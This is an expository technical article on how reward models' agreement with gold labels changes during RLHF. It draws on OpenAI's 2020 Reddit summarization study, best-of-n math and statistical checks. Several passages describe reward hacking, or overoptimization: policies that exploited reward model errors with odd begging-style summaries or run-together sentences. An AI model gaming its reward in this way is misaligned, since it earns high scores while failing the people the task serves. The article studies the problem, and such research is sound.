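# How reward model agreement with gold labels changes during policy optimization

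## What is measured, and against what

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a language model on people's judgments of its answers. People mark which of two answers to the same prompt they prefer. A second model, the reward model, learns to predict those choices by giving each answer a score, and the developers then adjust the language model so its answers score highly. Asking people about every answer during that adjustment would cost too much, so the reward model stands in for them.

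To evaluate a reward model, researchers take pairs of answers, compare the model's ranking with a judgment they treat as correct (the gold label), and count how often the two match. In *Lecture 9* of a course on RLHF, Lambert calls this accuracy "a proxy for a proxy", since the reward model is trained to imitate data that already captures people's wishes incompletely. Accuracy measured before policy optimization also applies only to the answers the language model gave at that point. As the language model changes, the reward model has to score texts less and less like those it learned from, and agreement with the gold labels may fall.

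If policy optimization goes far enough, the reward model's scores can keep rising while quality, as measured by the gold labels, falls. This is called overoptimization. Lambert distinguishes it from overfitting, in which a model does well on its training examples but badly on new ones. An overoptimized language model earns high scores on new prompts too, but those scores no longer reflect what people want.

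### From preference pairs to a reward model

The policy is the language model being trained. Given a prompt x, it assigns a probability π(y|x) to every possible answer y and answers by sampling from that distribution. A checkpoint is a copy of the policy saved at one point in training. A preference pair consists of a prompt, two answers and a label showing which answer is better.

Nearly all the reward models discussed here rest on a formula that Bradley and Terry published in 1952 for paired comparisons. It gives each answer a single number r, and turns the gap between two numbers into a probability:

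P(a beats b) = σ(r(a) − r(b)), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z))

Equal scores give 50%, a gap of 1 gives 73% and a gap of 2 gives 88%. Training looks for the scores that make the recorded choices most probable. In the form that *RewardUQ* (2026), a comparison of reward models that estimate their own uncertainty, sets out as standard, the model minimizes the average over all pairs of

loss = −log σ(r(preferred) − r(rejected))

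The loss is 0.13 for a pair that the model ranks correctly by a score gap of 2, 0.69 for a tie, and 2.13 for a pair ranked wrongly by a gap of 2, so confident mistakes dominate training. The loss depends only on the gaps between scores, so adding a constant to every score doesn't change it. *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues, 2020) therefore set a zero point by shifting its scores so that summaries written by people averaged 0. The formula also can't represent circular preferences (a over b, b over c, c over a) or groups of people with opposite tastes.

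The reward model that the policy trains against is the proxy reward model, or proxy for short.

### Two ways to optimize, and how far each one moves the policy

In reinforcement learning the policy writes answers, the proxy scores them, and an algorithm raises the probability of the answers that did better than expected. Stiennon and colleagues used PPO, an algorithm that limits how much the policy can change in one step, and gave it this reward:

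R(x, y) = r(x, y) − β log[π(y|x) / π₀(y|x)]

Here π₀ is the starting policy. The second term charges the policy for answers that it now produces more readily than it did at the start. It keeps the policy from collapsing onto one kind of answer, and it keeps the answers near those that the proxy saw in its own training. Averaged over the policy's answers, the logarithm in that term is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, or KL distance:

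KL = average over y drawn from π of log[π(y|x) / π₀(y|x)]

The KL divergence is zero when the two policies are identical, and it is measured in nats when computed with natural logarithms. At 10 nats, a typical answer from the optimized policy is about 22,000 (e¹⁰) times as probable as it was under the starting policy. The coefficient β sets how strongly training penalizes this divergence. With the same starting policy and proxy, three runs by Stiennon and colleagues ended at 3.8 nats with β = 0.10, 9.4 with β = 0.07 and 19.0 with β = 0.05.

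Best-of-n needs no training at all. It draws n answers from the starting policy and keeps the one that the proxy scores highest. This procedure amounts to a new policy, and its KL distance follows from a short calculation. Give each possible answer its rank u between 0 and 1 in the proxy's ordering. An ordinary draw has a uniformly distributed rank; the highest of n draws has density n·u^(n−1). The ratio of the new probability to the old one is thus n·u^(n−1), and the average of its logarithm is log n + (n − 1) × (average of log u). That last average is −1/n, so

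KL(best-of-n) = log n − (n − 1)/n

The distance is 1.8 nats for n = 16, 5.9 for n = 1,000, and 10.0 for n = 60,000, so the n required grows very quickly as the distance increases.

The calculation assumes that the n draws are all different. *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* (Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues, 2024) proves that in general the formula is only an upper bound. Its counterexample is a policy with two equally likely answers, one of which the proxy scores higher. Selection can at most return that answer every time, which gives a KL divergence of log 2 ≈ 0.69 nats from the initial policy, while the formula grows without limit as n increases. The paper also shows that if no single answer has a probability above δ, the formula's error is at most 2n(n − 1)δ. This bound is usually small for long free-form answers at moderate n, but not for tasks with only a handful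 of possible replies. *Information Theoretic Guarantees For Policy Alignment In Large Language Models* (2024) derives the same upper bound differently and adds bounds for related measures of divergence.

KL distance is a good measure for comparing policies optimized with the same method, but a poor one for comparing different methods. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, found that reinforcement learning requires far more KL than best-of-n for the same gain in score. They point out that some changes to a policy increase the distance without affecting the reward, and that a small, well-aimed change can alter behavior a great deal. They plot their results against the square root of the KL distance, as does much of the later work.

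### Three kinds of gold label

Human preferences come closest to what RLHF aims at, but they are noisy. The labeler ceiling, the rate at which two labelers agree, was 72% in the data that Stiennon and colleagues used to train their reward models. *Learning Query-Specific Rubrics from Human Preferences for DeepResearch Report Generation* (2026) reports almost the same rate, 71.4%, for experts who compared 5,651 pairs of research reports, and treats it as a practical upper bound for any model trained on those labels.

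Agreement between labelers is not a strict ceiling on reward model accuracy, because a model can match a single labeler more often than two labelers match each other. Suppose that on every pair 83% of people would choose the same answer. Two labelers then agree 72% of the time (0.83² + 0.17² ≈ 0.72), but a reward model that always picked the majority's answer would match a single labeler 83% of the time. Suppose instead that people are unanimous on 44% of pairs and evenly split on the rest. Two labelers again agree 72% of the time, but now no reward model can do better than 72%. The agreement rate is the same in both cases, so telling them apart takes several labels on each pair. Discussion can also reduce disagreement. In *DeepResearch RewardBench* (2026), three annotators with doctorates began at 63% agreement and reached about 85% after discussion, although discussion can produce conformity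 as well as insight.

A gold reward model is a second learned model that takes the place of human labelers. It labels the pairs that train the proxy and later scores the optimized policy's answers. *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (2023) explains that experimenters usually make it much larger than the proxy so that the standard, like human preferences, is too complex for the proxy to copy in full. This makes labels cheap, and because Gao and colleagues always marked the answer with the higher gold score as preferred, their labels are also free of noise, so the maximum possible agreement is 100%. Such an experiment shows how a proxy drifts from a fixed standard but not how far that standard is from what people want, which Gao and colleagues name as their main limitation. The gold model may share the proxy's blind spots and miss errors that a person would catch. Its behavior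 can also change on unfamiliar text, as *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models* (2026) cautions about its own results. In one of that paper's runs, 94% of the policy's answers opened with the same line at the checkpoint that the gold model rated highest.

An answer key is available when a task has a checkable result, such as the final number in a mathematics problem or a program that must pass tests. The key measures only whether the result is correct. Gupta and Joshi (2026), in *Checking the Checkers*, a survey of 58 studies, note that a right answer reached through flawed steps passes as right. The checking software also makes mistakes, and whether it tends to reject correct answers or accept wrong ones depends on the task. *From Accuracy to Robustness* (2025) found that rule-based checkers recognized only 84% of the correct answers in one widely used mathematics dataset, mostly because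 they could not match equivalent forms of the same answer. Software tests tend to accept wrong programs instead. Gupta and Joshi cite a programming benchmark whose original tests accepted 15.3% of the samples that a longer set of tests rejected, although inspection showed that about half of those samples were correct. In pairwise comparisons, an answer key can rank two answers only when one is right and the other wrong.

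### Agreement, calibration error and the Brier score

Pairwise agreement, or accuracy, is the share of pairs that the proxy and the gold labels rank the same way. Random guessing would score 50% on average. Agreement doesn't measure the proxy's confidence, which the Bradley–Terry formula expresses as a probability for each ranking. Calibration is how closely those probabilities match the rate at which the proxy is right.

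For example, a proxy might score ten pairs of answers. On five pairs it gives its favored answer a 90% chance of being the better one, and on the other five it gives 60%. If it is right on three pairs in each group, agreement is 6 out of 10, or 60%.

The expected calibration error (ECE) is calculated over pairs grouped into bins by stated probability. Each bin's gap is the difference between its average stated probability and the share of its pairs predicted correctly, and the ECE is the average of these gaps, weighted by the number of pairs in each bin. The first bin has a gap of 0.90 − 0.60 = 0.30, the second has none, and each holds half of the pairs, so the ECE is 0.15.

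The Brier score is the average squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, where the outcome is 1 if the call is right and 0 if it is wrong. In the first bin, a right call adds 0.01 to the total and a wrong one adds 0.81. In the second, they add 0.16 and 0.36. The total over ten pairs is 2.85, which gives a Brier score of 0.285. Lower scores are better, and a forecaster who said 50% every time would score 0.25. The proxy ranks more than half the pairs correctly, but its probabilities are less accurate than a constant 50%.

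The two error measures can give conflicting results. As *Know What You Don't Know* (2025) points out, a predictor that always outputs the overall average has an ECE of zero even though it cannot distinguish one case from another. A proxy that assigned 60% confidence to all ten pairs would have a perfect ECE but a Brier score of 0.24, barely better than the coin's. A low ECE therefore means little without the agreement rate.

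Reported values depend on how pairs are ordered and whether the gold labels include noise. Preference datasets list the winner first, so every outcome is a 1 in that order. *RewardUQ* therefore counts each pair twice, once in each order, with opposite labels. Noise-free labels from a gold model also distort the proxy's confidence, because narrow and wide wins get the same label. Gao and colleagues rescaled their proxies' scores afterwards to correct for this.

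### Which pairs: one checkpoint, two checkpoints, or averages

A reward model's accuracy depends on the answer pairs used to measure it. *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (2025) defines accuracy relative to a chosen distribution of pairs, and warns that accuracy on benchmark pairs can mislead because during RLHF the proxy reward model scores only the current policy's outputs. Three different quantities appear in the literature under similar names.

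Within-policy agreement compares the proxy with gold labels on pairs of answers from the same checkpoint. Stiennon and colleagues chose such pairs, drawn with the same sampling settings, so that differences in quality between policies could not affect the result. Cross-policy agreement uses pairs with one answer from each of two checkpoints. The proxy can do well on these pairs merely by favoring a trait that separates the checkpoints, such as length, if the better checkpoint's answers have more of it. Checkpoint-level agreement measures whether the proxy and the gold labels rank the same checkpoint higher on average.

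The invented scores below cover two proxies and four answers to one prompt, two from an early checkpoint and two from a late one.

| | Gold score | Proxy A | Proxy B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early checkpoint, answer 1 | 5 | 6 | 3 |
| Early checkpoint, answer 2 | 6 | 5 | 4 |
| Late checkpoint, answer 1 | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| Late checkpoint, answer 2 | 2 | 1 | 9 |
| Within-policy pairs ranked as gold ranks them | | 0 of 2 | 2 of 2 |
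| Pairs from different checkpoints ranked as gold ranks them | | 4 of 4 | 2 of 4 |
| Better checkpoint on average | early | early | late |

Proxy A ranks every within-policy pair incorrectly but still identifies the better checkpoint. Proxy B ranks all of those pairs correctly, but one inflated score raises its average for the late checkpoint above its average for the early one. A developer who tracked only Proxy B's average would think the policy had improved when its gold scores had collapsed.

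With real judgments, too, agreement on single pairs can differ from agreement on system rankings. Han and Kim (2026), in *Swapping the Judge Changes the Ranking*, had five language models judge 4,000 pairs of answers from Chatbot Arena, a website where users vote between two anonymous systems. All five matched the users poorly on single pairs, with a median Cohen's κ (0 at chance, 1 at full agreement) of 0.22. When Han and Kim combined each judge's verdicts to rank nine systems, the correlation with the users' ranking ranged from 0.17 for one judge to 0.89 for two others. Those two needed only 25 verdicts to find the users' favorite in 22 of 23 system pairs, while the weakest judge failed on 16 of the 23 even with up to 100. Averaging cancels scattered errors but not errors that always favor one side. However, these were finished systems from several companies, and checkpoints from one training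 run are much more alike. Gao, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Re-evaluating Automatic LLM System Ranking for Alignment with Human Preference*, found that automatic rankings match human ones far less well when the systems are of similar quality, and they give checkpoints of one model as a typical case.

### How many labeled pairs a five-point drop requires

An agreement rate p from n independent pairs has a standard error of √(p(1 − p)/n). Suppose agreement falls from 70% at one checkpoint to 65% at a later one. To have an 80% chance of detecting the drop, at the usual 5% significance level, an experimenter needs

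n ≈ (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.70 × 0.30 + 0.65 × 0.35) / 0.05² ≈ 1,370

labeled pairs at each checkpoint, or about 2,700 in all. Noise in the labels raises the number. If each label has a 17% chance of being wrong, independently of the proxy's own errors, a true drop of five points shows up as one of 3.3 points, and the requirement grows to about 3,400 pairs per checkpoint. Pairs that have a prompt or an answer in common are not independent either, and count for less than their number.

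Few studies with human labels are that large. Stiennon and colleagues report standard errors of 1.1 and 2.1 points for their larger reward model's agreement with labelers before and after reinforcement learning. The difference between the two agreement rates therefore has a standard error of 2.4 points, so a five-point drop would barely have been statistically significant.

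## OpenAI's summarization study: human agreement before and after reinforcement learning

The earliest case comes from OpenAI, where Stiennon and colleagues trained language models in 2020 to summarize Reddit posts. Their larger reward model agreed with labelers on 69.7% of summary pairs before the policy's reinforcement learning and 62.3% after. The labelers seem to have agreed less with each other on the later summaries too, so the drop alone doesn't show that the reward model had become worse. The team separately optimized policies much harder against an older reward model, until its scores went up while people's opinion of the summaries went down.

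### The task and the labelers

Reddit users often add a one- or two-sentence summary to a long post, marked "TL;DR" for "too long; didn't read". From about 3 million such posts, Stiennon and colleagues kept 123,169 whose summaries were 24 to 48 tokens long (tokens are the word fragments a language model processes). About two thirds of the posts concern relationships. The team used each poster's own summary as the reference, and defined a good summary as one that conveys the post faithfully to someone who can read only the summary.

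OpenAI's *Learning to summarize with human feedback* reports that the project used about 80 labelers. In an earlier project, labelers had often given high ratings to summaries that the researchers thought were average, and the trained models had learned the same preference. This time the team paid labelers by the hour, trained each one, and kept only those who worked fast enough and agreed with the researchers often enough. Before reading the post, labelers wrote down what each of two summaries seemed to mean, which exposed ambiguities that are easy to miss after reading it. They then compared the summaries on a 9-point confidence scale.

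Even with these precautions, the labels were noisy. On pairs from the smaller starting model, labelers agreed with researchers 77% of the time, and researchers agreed with one another 73% of the time. Taking the majority vote of three labelers raised agreement with the researchers from 72% to 77% on the part of the training data the team could check. The team still collected only one label for most pairs, because it preferred labeling more pairs to having more accurate labels.

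### Four generations of reward models

The starting policies were "supervised" models, trained to imitate the reference summaries. The team collected comparisons in large batches, trained a new reward model on all the labels gathered so far, and then sampled new summaries from policies optimized against it. The two main model sizes were 1.3 billion and 6.7 billion parameters (1.3B and 6.7B). The totals below are sums of the counts Stiennon and colleagues list for each source of training pairs.

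| Reward model | Size | Training pairs | New sources of summaries |
|---|---|---|---|
| rm1 | 1.3B | 10,790 | References and an early supervised model |
| rm2 | 6.7B | 41,914 | Later supervised models; best-of-8 with rm1 |
| rm3 | 1.3B and 6.7B | 47,145 | Best-of-n with rm2; a policy trained by reinforcement learning against rm1 |
| rm4 | 1.3B and 6.7B | 64,709 | Best-of-n with rm3; three policies trained by reinforcement learning against rm3 |

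The researchers had no systematic plan for which policies to sample, and they write that a simpler procedure could probably reproduce their results. The two versions of rm4 are the final reward models. The researchers optimized the 6.7B supervised model against the 6.7B rm4 to get the final policy, which is 14 nats from the supervised model.

Labelers preferred this policy's summaries to the reference summaries about 70% of the time, or 65% after a correction for the policy's longer summaries. When labelers rated individual summaries from 1 to 7 for overall quality, they gave a 7 to 45% of the policy's summaries and 20% of those from the supervised model of the same size. The decline in agreement therefore began while the policy was still far better than the one it started from, and it isn't a sign of overoptimization.

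### Agreement on pairs from the same policy

The team measured agreement on within-policy pairs, sampled at a setting that makes a model vary its answers. It compared a labeler's choice with those of the final reward models, other labelers and several simple measures. The simple measures included ROUGE, a standard score for how many words and phrases a summary shares with the reference, and log probability, which ranks a summary higher if a supervised model would be more likely to write it. For each comparison, the table gives the percentage of pairs on which the choices matched, with standard errors.

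| | Pairs from 1.3B supervised model | Pairs from 6.7B supervised model | Pairs from 6.7B policy after reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6.7B reward model | 70.8 ± 1.8 | 69.7 ± 1.1 | 62.3 ± 2.1 |
| 1.3B reward model | 65.8 ± 2.0 | 67.5 ± 1.1 | 57.4 ± 2.0 |
| Another labeler | 68.6 ± 1.7 | 70.8 ± 2.6 | 60.4 ± 5.9 |
| ROUGE | 57.7 ± 1.3 | 56.9 ± 0.6 | 49.9 ± 2.1 |
| Log probability, 6.7B supervised | 61.9 ± 2.1 | 54.3 ± 1.2 | 47.3 ± 2.2 |
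| Log probability, 1.3B supervised | 58.7 ± 2.0 | 54.5 ± 1.2 | 48.0 ± 2.2 |
| Choosing the longer summary | 54.4 ± 1.3 | 56.9 ± 0.6 | 55.8 ± 2.2 |

The two columns for 6.7B models give the cleanest comparison, since the policy in the last column started as the model in the column before it. Over those 14 nats, the 6.7B reward model's agreement with humans fell from 69.7% to 62.3%, so it kept more than half of its advantage over chance. ROUGE lost about as many points, but it started at only 56.9% and ended at chance. Log probability finished slightly below 50%.

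The smaller reward model's agreement with people fell by 10.1 points, although nobody had optimized this policy against it. The figures don't fit the explanation that the policy earned its scores by exploiting errors peculiar to the 6.7B reward model, because then that model's agreement should have fallen most and the smaller model's much less. The two reward models learned from the same labels, so they may share errors that the policy could exploit, but this can't explain the fall in agreement for ROUGE, which isn't trained on the labels. The reward models also agreed less with each other, making the same choice on 78.8% of pairs from the 6.7B supervised model and on 71.4% after reinforcement learning.

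### What the error bars allow

The 7.4-point fall has a standard error of 2.4 points, which gives a 95% interval of about 3 to 12 points. For the smaller reward model, the interval is about 6 to 15 points. Neither fall is likely to be due to chance.

The labelers' agreement fell by more, from 70.8% to 60.4%, but the figure after reinforcement learning is based on few pairs. Its standard error of 5.9 points is about what 70 independent pairs would give. The 95% interval for the change runs from a 2-point gain to a 23-point drop, so this comparison alone can't establish that labelers agree less on optimized summaries. The reward model's agreement fell 3 points less than the labelers' did, with a standard error of about 7 points if the errors are treated as independent. The reward model's agreement may therefore have fallen no more than the labelers', or it may have fallen by as much as 10 points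 more.

Other evidence also suggests that the optimized pairs were harder to judge. The researchers agreed with one another least, about 65% of the time, when they compared two varied samples from a single policy trained by reinforcement learning. They agreed about 80% of the time when they compared a supervised model's summary with a reference. A policy that gets the top score 45% of the time will also often produce two summaries that are both good, and a narrower range of quality would lower everyone's agreement.

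Cleaner labels would help separate the two explanations. Stiennon and colleagues compared the 6.7B reward model with the majority verdict of at least three labelers and found 77.8% agreement before reinforcement learning and 75.0% after. The drop is small, but both figures have standard errors of about 10 points, and 15 matches in 20 pairs would produce the second figure.

Agreement could also depend on who labeled the pairs and when. Huang, Noukhovitch and colleagues (2024), in *The N+ Implementation Details of RLHF with PPO*, reproduced the procedure with openly available models and tested their reward models on the human comparisons that OpenAI had released. Their largest reward model, with 6.9 billion parameters, agreed with the human label on 68.9% of the test pairs overall, but its accuracy ranged from 63% to 77% across batches of labels. A gap of seven points is well within this variation.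 The batches differ in the policies they sample as well as in date, and OpenAI documented them only sparsely, so it is hard to say how much of the variation comes from the labelers. Stiennon and colleagues checked whether labeling standards drifted by including comparisons between supervised and reference summaries in most batches. Each side's share of wins stayed about the same, which makes a large drift unlikely.

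### A reward model that had already learned from optimized summaries

The 62.3% was measured on text that was partly familiar to the reward model. About 12,100 of the 64,709 pairs used to train the final reward models contain at least one summary from a policy optimized against rm3 by reinforcement learning. In 8,665 of those pairs, both summaries come from the same such policy, as in the comparisons in the agreement tables. Those policies were 1.3B models between 3.8 and 19.0 nats from their starting points. The final policy's distance of 14 nats is within that range, though distances may not be fully comparable between models of different sizes.

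By contrast, only 650 training pairs include a summary from the 6.7B supervised model, and none contain two of its summaries. The reward model still did better on that model's pairs than on optimized pairs, although it had trained on many pairs from other supervised models, whose summaries are probably similar. A change of subject also reduced its performance less than optimization did. On summaries of news articles, which were absent from its training comparisons, the 6.7B reward model agreed with labelers 66.5% of the time, while labelers agreed with each other 66.9% of the time. These summaries came from a supervised model at a less varied sampling setting, so the comparison is loose, but it suggests that unfamiliar text only partly explains the reward model's difficulty with optimized pairs.

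A reward model without this training might have lost more than 7.4 points. The agreement tables cover only the final models, so they don't show how rm1, which was not trained on optimized summaries, would have ranked the same pairs. Overall accuracy on held-out pairs wouldn't reveal much about the benefit either. Stiennon and colleagues found that doubling the training data raised that accuracy by about 1.1 points. At that rate, the 17,564 pairs added between rm3 and rm4 would add about half a point, even if they greatly improved accuracy on optimized summaries, which most of them contain.

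Collecting new labels for new policies is expensive. *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), which uses the same Reddit task, instead retrains the reward model on the old comparisons, weighted to correct for the change in the policy. It reports more accurate reward models on the current policy's samples, and better final policies than standard PPO, without additional data.

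### Optimizing until the score misleads

The study's best-known experiment used a different reward model, the 1.3B rm3, and a different question for labelers. Stiennon and colleagues trained a series of policies against rm3, each with a different KL penalty. Labelers then compared each policy's summaries with the references. The team checked how often the policy's summaries won against how often rm3 predicted they would.

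Each released comparison is labeled with the policy it came from. Huang and colleagues count six policies in the series, at 2, 6, 9, 22, 69 and 260 nats, each with between 740 and 1,084 comparisons against references. If the published curve is based on these comparisons, each point on it has a standard error below 2 percentage points, small enough to show a large rise or fall clearly.

Labelers liked the summaries better after light optimization, but with more optimization the share of wins fell behind the prediction, and eventually the reward model became "anti-correlated with human preferences". *Measuring Goodhart's law*, a later OpenAI article on optimizing imperfect measures, puts the usual turning point for reinforcement learning in settings such as summarization at around 10 nats. The final policies reached 14 nats for the 6.7B model and 18 for the 1.3B model, and people still preferred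 their summaries to the references. Those policies trained against rm4, and a policy somewhat past its best can still be good, so 10 nats is a rough guide for the reward models of that time. At the peak, the best samples had about the same predicted reward as the 99th percentile of reference summaries, so a policy optimized further has to write summaries that score higher than almost anything a Reddit user wrote.

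The policy farthest from the supervised baseline, which Stiennon and colleagues call the KL 250 model, wrote in a peculiar style. Its summary of a post by a man who wondered whether he was too old for gymnastics begins "28yo dude stubbornly postponees start pursuing gymnastics hobby citing logistics reasons despite obvious interest???" The rest is a complaint about the negative effects and a plea for change. Summaries of posts about a broken fridge, a secretive girlfriend and a roommate's rent follow nearly the same pattern, including the misspellings. The researchers note that the summaries still convey the rough gist of the posts.

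Tests on the final reward models suggest a possible source of this style. The team took summaries of posts that told embarrassing stories but didn't ask for advice, and added "What should I do?" to them. The 1.3B reward model scored the original summary higher only 34% of the time, compared with 75% for the 6.7B model. Both also tended to score longer summaries higher. When people improved a summary by shortening it, the 6.7B model scored the improved version higher in 66% of cases, while human judges preferred it in 76%. When the improvement made the summary longer, both the model's scores and the judges favored it about 89% of the time. The connection to the style is a guess, because the policies in the series were trained against rm3 rather than these models, but optimizing against a reward model with such errors would be expected to produce long summaries that end by begging for help.

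### Why the anti-correlation concerns whole policies

Each policy has two averages, the predicted share of wins against the references and the actual share, and "anti-correlated" describes how these averages are related across the series. The experiment doesn't measure whether rm3 ranked most pairs of summaries the wrong way round. In the terms used earlier, the correlation measures checkpoint-level agreement, except that the policies come from separate training runs instead of successive moments in one run. The curve therefore shows how far a policy can move before people like it less, but not when in training that happens.

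Agreement on pairs from the KL 250 policy could be below 50% or well above it. Suppose every summary from that policy contains the same odd phrases, and these add 5 points to each score. The reward model would then wrongly prefer these summaries to reference summaries or to those from a less optimized policy. When it compares two summaries from the KL 250 policy, the 5 points cancel, and the ranking still depends on what the reward model has learned about coverage or accuracy. The published samples share a style, which gives this possibility some support.

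One can't use the released labels to measure how well a reward model ranks two summaries from the policy at 69 nats, or two from the policy at 260, because the tally by Huang and colleagues lists no such pairs. It does list roughly 190 to 390 comparisons between every two policies in the series, so one could measure how well a reward model ranks summaries from different policies.

Huang and colleagues ran into a similar reversal by accident. Two of their runs with a model of 1 billion parameters ended at about 50 and 85 nats. Both achieved a higher reward than the other runs, even after the penalty for distance, yet GPT-3.5, which served as the judge, chose their summaries over the references less than 20% of the time. The policies had started running whole sentences together without spaces. However, the reward model in these runs was poor from the start. It agreed with GPT-3.5 on only about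 40% of preference pairs, whereas the two larger reward models agreed on 73% and 77%. Optimizing such a poor reward model is unlikely to produce summaries that GPT-3.5 rates more highly, even before the policy finds any loopholes.

### Best-of-n up to 2,048 samples

Stiennon and colleagues also ran best-of-n with up to 2,048 summaries from the 1.3B supervised model. They ranked the summaries separately with both versions of rm4, an earlier 1.3B reward model trained on about three quarters as much data, and ROUGE. Best-of-n suits a comparison between such different measures because it depends only on the order of the scores, so differences in scale don't affect which summary wins.

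Human preference peaked at a smaller n when summaries were selected by ROUGE than when they were selected by any of the reward models, and the peak was much lower. Quality also fell much faster after the peak with ROUGE. This fits the agreement tables, where ROUGE agreed with human labelers only 7 or 8 percentage points more often than chance on the supervised models' summaries. Selecting by a measure with so little information about quality improves summaries less, and the measure's errors outweigh the gains sooner.

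The milder decline for the reward models under best-of-n doesn't rule out a collapse like the one in the KL series, because even at n = 2,048 the best-of-n formula gives a distance of only 6.6 nats, a small fraction of what reinforcement learning covered. The curves are also less precise at high n. At n = 1,024, the released data contain 218 comparisons with references for the 1.3B rm4 and 247 for the 6.7B version, which gives standard errors of just over 3 points, so a small drop there could easily go unnoticed.

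Stiennon and colleagues compared best-of-n and reinforcement learning at the same average reward, rather than at the same distance from the supervised model. Labelers judged the summaries to be of similar quality, although the policies trained by reinforcement learning had moved farther from the supervised model to reach that reward.

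## Why agreement can fall although the reward model has not changed

Policy optimization makes low-scoring answers rarer, so two answers from the trained policy usually have closer proxy scores than two answers from the starting policy. Close pairs are harder for any judge, human or machine, to rank. Agreement on within-policy pairs can therefore fall during training even if the reward model judges each answer as well as before. This is the main difficulty in interpreting any curve of agreement against training, and in a simple case the size of the effect can be calculated.

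### From correlation to agreement

Suppose that the proxy and gold scores of answers to one prompt are jointly normal with correlation ρ, so that plotting one against the other gives an oval cloud of points. Draw two answers and subtract the second one's scores from the first one's. The two differences, one in proxy score and one in gold score, average zero and have the same correlation ρ. The proxy ranks the pair as the gold labels do whenever the differences have the same sign. Meyer (2009), in *The Bivariate Normal Copula*, gives the probability that both are negative as 1/4 + arcsin(ρ)/2π, a result known since the 19th century. Both are positive equally often, so

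agreement = 1/2 + arcsin(ρ)/π

A correlation of 0 between proxy and gold scores gives 50% pairwise agreement, 0.5 gives 67% and 0.7 gives 75%. Even at 0.9, the proxy ranks one pair in seven incorrectly.

*Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation* (Wen, Lou and colleagues, 2024) treats the proxy score as the gold score plus independent normal noise. It writes agreement as an integral and evaluates it numerically, but the formula above gives the integral's exact value, with ρ equal to the gold score's standard deviation divided by the proxy score's. *Comparison of correlation-based measures of concordance in terms of asymptotic variance* (2020) gives the equivalent relation for all elliptical distributions, which include the normal and some distributions with much heavier tails.

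### What selection does to the correlation

Psychologists have long known this problem, called range restriction, from entrance exams. A university that admits applicants by exam score may later find only a weak relation between the admitted students' scores and their grades, even if the exam predicted grades well among all the applicants. The admitted students differ little in exam score, so everything else that affects grades counts for more. According to *Correcting the predictive validity of a selection test*, the psychologist Cyril Burt called it a "time-honoured fallacy" to judge an exam by how well it ranks the people it has already selected.

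Pfaffel, Kollmayer and colleagues (2016), in *A Missing Data Approach to Correct for Direct and Indirect Range Restrictions*, set out the standard formula for recovering the original correlation from the restricted one. Solving it the other way round gives the correlation after selection:

ρ after selection = ρu / √(1 − ρ² + ρ²u²)

Here u is the standard deviation of the proxy scores after selection divided by their standard deviation before it. The formula assumes that the average gold score rises in a straight line with the proxy score and that the scatter around the line is the same everywhere. It works reasonably well on real data. The textbook chapter *Direct Selection* uses the scores of people who took both main American college admissions tests, the SAT and the ACT. The correlation between the tests is 0.66 in the full sample and 0.43 among people who scored above 1200 on the SAT,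 where u is 0.51. The formula predicts 0.41 for this group.

Best-of-n is selection of exactly this kind. *Accurate approximation of the expected value, standard deviation, and probability density function* provides a formula for the spread of the largest of n normal draws. For n = 16 it gives a variance of about 0.295 of the original, so u = 0.54. With ρ = 0.7, the correlation among best-of-16 winners is

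0.7 × 0.543 / √(0.51 + 0.49 × 0.295) = 0.47

and agreement falls from 75% to 66%. The reward model is the same, and so is the noise. The table extends the calculation to other values of n, with the gold score in standard deviations of the starting policy's answers.

| n | KL distance (nats) | Correlation | Agreement | Rise in average gold score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0.70 | 75% | 0 |
| 4 | 0.6 | 0.57 | 69% | 0.7 |
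| 16 | 1.8 | 0.47 | 66% | 1.2 |
| 64 | 3.2 | 0.40 | 63% | 1.6 |
| 1,000 | 5.9 | 0.33 | 61% | 2.3 |

Agreement falls by 14 points while the answers keep getting better. These figures are illustrative, derived from standard results rather than measured. The winners' scores aren't quite normally distributed, but for n = 16 this changes the agreement rate by less than half a point.

Unlike best-of-n, reinforcement learning may make answers alike in every respect, including those that the proxy misjudges. The proxy's errors then shrink along with the differences it measures correctly, so its agreement with a noise-free gold model need not fall. Its agreement with people would still fall, because labelers don't become more careful when the answers are closer.

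By the formulas above, shrinking the proxy's spread to 57% of its earlier value would account for the whole 7.4-point drop in OpenAI's summarization study. Best-of-16 shrinks the spread by about that much. Stiennon and colleagues' published agreement tables don't include the spread, so we can't tell from them whether this happened.

### A reward model that does get worse

Real deterioration changes the average gold score at a given proxy score. If the policy learns to use a phrase that raises the proxy score without improving the answer, answers with a proxy score of 2 will have a lower average gold score than before. Selecting answers with high proxy scores does not by itself change this average, even though the selected answers' gold scores fall short of their proxy scores (the regressional form of Goodhart's law).

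The next table compares the two situations. The middle column shows the best-of-16 winners from above. The last column shows a policy that has moved to a new kind of answer, on which the proxy scores are as spread out as at the start but have a correlation of only 0.47 with the gold scores. The labelers in the example judge by the gold score plus their own noise, with enough noise that two of them agree on 72% of pairs from the starting policy. A margin of 1 is one standard deviation of the starting policy's scores.

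| | Starting policy | Same reward model, closer answers | Worse reward model, same spread |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proxy agrees with gold | 75% | 66% | 66% |
| Proxy agrees with a labeler | 69% | 61% | 62% |
| Two labelers agree | 72% | 68% | 72% |
| Proxy agrees with gold at a proxy margin of 1 | 76% | 76% | 65% |
| Proxy agrees with gold at a gold margin of 1 | 76% | 68% | 65% |

The first two rows can't tell the situations apart, and those are the figures that experiments usually report.

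### Checks that separate the two

Measuring the labeler ceiling again on the optimized policy's answers can help show whether harder pairs caused the fall in agreement. If the labelers agree with each other as often as before, harder pairs are an unlikely explanation. If they agree less often, the result is harder to interpret, because a reward model can lose more agreement than the labelers do without having become any worse. In the example, closer answers lower the proxy's agreement with a labeler by 8 points and the labelers' agreement with each other by only 4, because the selection removed differences in proxy score and left much of the variation in quality. The check also needs many pairs with two labels each, which the 2020 study lacked after reinforcement learning. It can't be used with a noise-free gold model, where the ceiling is always 100%.

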